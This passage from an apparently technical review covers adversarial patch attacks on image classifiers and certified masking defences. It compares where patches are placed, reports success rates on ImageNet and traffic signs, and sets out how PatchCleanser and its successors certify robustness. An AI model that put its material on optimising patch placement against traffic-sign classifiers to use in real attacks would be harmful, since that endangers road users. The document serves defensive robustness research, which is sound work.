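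The advantage of optimising the location is less clear than it looks in the table, because the methods used different amounts of computation. Training with four directions used 125 model runs per attack, and training with random places used only 25. When Rao and colleagues gave every method 50 runs, random placement had an error of 35.7% on CIFAR-10, against 56.5% with four directions. It also beat the 45.1% that four directions reached in the table with 125 runs. On CIFAR-10, extra steps on the pattern seem to have helped more than a search over positions. On GTSRB, optimising in one direction still had a lower error than random placement, 10.4% against 20.0%.

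Testing with too few attack iterations can also make a model look much more robust than it is. With three attempts and random placement, the CIFAR-10 model trained on randomly placed patches had an error of 16.8% after 50 iterations and 57.2% after 1,000.

These results also don't cover every position. To avoid hiding the object, Rao and colleagues kept the patch off the central 10 by 10 pixels, which leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions. Their search is local, moving the patch 2 pixels at a time, so it can miss the most damaging position. Trying one finished pattern at all 336 positions would be a useful check and would take only 336 model runs.

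Rao and colleagues mapped the positions of successful patches on example images. Almost any permitted position worked against a normally trained model, but only particular positions worked after adversarial training. If this holds in general, adversarial training also makes attacks less tolerant of misplacement, because the successful positions form a small cluster and a slight shift can move the patch outside it. Training also helped against a single pattern used on all images. For one target class, it reduced the error from 74.8% to 9.1%, close to the 8.8% without an attack.

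### Success at the best location

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured the effect of a patch's position separately from that of its pattern. They took ten existing patches, each optimised for one target class, and pasted them at every second pixel position on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They counted a placement as a success if it changed a correct label to an incorrect one.

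They also propose a way to choose a position without querying the attacked model. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to an object class or the background, locates the object, and the patch goes where it covers as much of the object as possible. The table compares this guided placement with random placement, the best of four preset positions, and the best position found for each image, all on an ordinary ResNet-50.

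| Patch | Width | Preset | Random | Guided | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 pixels | 32% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate | 25 pixels | 15% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Guitar | 50 pixels | 27% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Guitar | 25 pixels | 16% | 19% | 22% | 82% |

Kimhi and colleagues report that guided placement beats random placement by an average of 8 percentage points and preset placement by 13. Their results for the 50-pixel plate patch on four ordinary classifiers give gains of 6.5 and 13 points. Guided placement also did better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, succeeding on 39% of images, compared with 36% for random placement and 31% for preset placement. That model was trained with fast adversarial training, which targets small changes to every pixel, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on patches would do.

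The last column matters more for a robustness test. With the larger plate patch, guided placement found a successful position for 46% of images, but one existed for 84%. Some of the gap is probably due to the patch covering the object, as the grey control patches do. The figures may rest on fewer images than the description implies. Sweeping all 50,000 photographs with ten patches in three sizes would take billions of model runs, but the paper reports 110 million, enough for a few hundred photographs.

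Kimhi and colleagues also count the images that the patch fools at more than a given share of positions. This comes closer to measuring tolerance, but it doesn't show whether, say, 30% of positions form one large cluster or many scattered spots, and the patch would tolerate jitter only within a cluster.

### Masks that cover every position

Certified defences prove that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position. Trying positions one by one cannot prove this, because the attacker can also change the pattern. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists.

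*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) used classifiers whose internal features each depend on only a small part of the image, for instance 17 by 17 pixels. A small patch can then corrupt only a few features. Those features need abnormally large values to dominate the result, and the defence detects and removes such values. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each feature can depend on a region larger than the whole image, so a small patch can corrupt many more of them. However, restricting the features in this way lowers accuracy a lot.

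*PatchCleanser* (2021) leaves the classifier unchanged and blanks out parts of the image with square masks, placed so that any patch of the assumed size lies entirely under at least one of them. If the masks are placed every s pixels and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide. For example, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) protects images 32 pixels wide against patches 5 pixels wide, using masks 9 pixels wide placed every 5 pixels. A patch on columns 13 to 17 lies under the mask on columns 10 to 18. Six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks.

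The defended model then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the copy's label never changes, return it.
3. If no copy passes step 2, return the majority label.

To certify a clean image, the program checks that the classifier gives the correct label for all 666 choices of one or two masks. If an attacker then adds a patch to a certified image, some mask M hides the patch completely. The copy with M is identical to the clean image with M, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A copy with a wrong label can't pass step 2, because adding M hides the patch and restores the correct label. The program therefore returns the correct label if it is in the majority,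 because no wrong label can overturn it, and also if it is in the minority, because the copy with M passes step 2.

This proof requires only a fixed number of model runs and no analysis of the network's internal calculations, so it works for classifiers too large for the verifiers that prove an attack region.

### Why jitter no longer matters on a certified image

A certificate that covers every patch position and pattern also covers shifts and changes in opacity. A shifted patch is a patch at another position, and a change in opacity only produces pixel colours that the attacker could have chosen anyway. On a certified image, the attack therefore fails at every placement, however well it tolerates jitter.

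Rotation and enlargement can push a patch beyond the size limit that a certificate assumes. A square patch 32 pixels wide, turned by 5 degrees and enlarged by 5%, needs an upright box about 36.4 pixels wide. That can touch 38 columns of pixels, so a certificate for 32-pixel patches no longer applies. The defender can assume a larger patch, with a small loss of certified accuracy. On ImageNet, raising the limit from 2% of the pixels (32 by 32) to 3% (about 39 by 39, enough for this example) lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 62.1% to 59.0%, according to *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

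Each certificate covers one image, so if the camera moves, the new photograph needs its own, and a sign that is safe in one frame may not be safe in the next. The coloured dots on a camera lens and the shadows discussed earlier usually cover more than a small square, so these certificates don't apply to them. An image without a certificate may still be safe, but the attack's tolerance to jitter matters for it.

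### Accuracy and run time

The table compares defences on ImageNet for patches of about 2% of the image. The figures come from Lyu and colleagues and from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). PatchCURE (2023) is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. All the classifiers except PatchGuard's are vision transformers.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
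| None | 84.8% | none |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5%, as claimed |

PatchCleanser loses less than 1 point of ordinary accuracy, but over a third of images have no certificate. CertMask appears to do better with a single round of masks. It places them so that exactly k masks hide any given patch, and if the labels of the masked copies disagree, it returns a label that occurs exactly k times. Lyu and colleagues prove how many masks this coverage needs, but none of their four theorems proves that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose k is 6 and a seventh mask hides most of the patch, so that this copy also gets the correct label. The correct label then occurs seven times, and the rule falls back on the majority label, which the attacker may control. CertMask's 75.5% is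 therefore not comparable with the other figures until someone proves the voting step.

CertMask's speed advantage is also doubtful. The paper compares one round of n masks with PatchCleanser's n² pairs, but n differs between the two methods. By the paper's formula, the settings behind the 75.5% need 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666 model runs, and only 36 when the model gives the same prediction for every masked copy.

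Certified accuracy falls further when an image contains several objects. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and protects each answer with PatchCleanser. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, average precision was 91.1% without the defence and 85.3% with it. Certified average precision was 44.9% for patches covering up to 2% of the image.

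Part of that certified figure comes from an argument about position. Suppose a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and people, none of which has a certificate of its own. If the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only to a patch at the bottom left and the people only to one near the top, a single patch can't hide all three, so at least one is guaranteed to be detected. Using this argument raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%. Jacob and colleagues also found that using 16 masks instead of 36 lost at most 2 points and cut the number of one- and two-mask combinations from 666 to 136.

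Traffic signs are harder to certify because the masks can hide the symbol that identifies the sign. Each mask in the example above covers 81 pixels to guard against a 25-pixel patch. Saxena and colleagues found that any one of the four central masks raised the error of a small, normally trained network to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in their test was certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. A normally trained ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4.8%, and training it on images with pairs of these masks raised that to 60.0%.

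Without an attack, the defended model was 93.7% accurate, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained, undefended network. Its accuracy fell to 85.7% under patches optimised against the undefended classifier. Under the worst possible patches, its accuracy must lie between 60.0%, the proven lower limit, and 85.7%, because those patches would reduce accuracy at least as much as the ones tested. Rao and colleagues reported a 10.6% error for traffic signs, but they did not prove a lower limit on accuracy, and their patches, although larger, could not cover the centre.

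PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean image, but a deployed system may receive one that already carries a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking defences can never certify an image whose patch fools the undefended classifier. The mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the masked copies can't all agree with the original wrong label. MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks to allow for the existing patch and one more. In a test on ImageNet with real attacks and 32-pixel patches, it correctly labelled and certified 24.8% of the images whose patches had fooled the undefended model, while PatchCURE certified none.

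That ability lowers certified accuracy on clean images, as the table shows. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, about 2.4 seconds per image. That is comparable to the 38 to 40 hours Zhou and colleagues report for PatchCleanser, and far too slow for a camera that delivers many frames a second.
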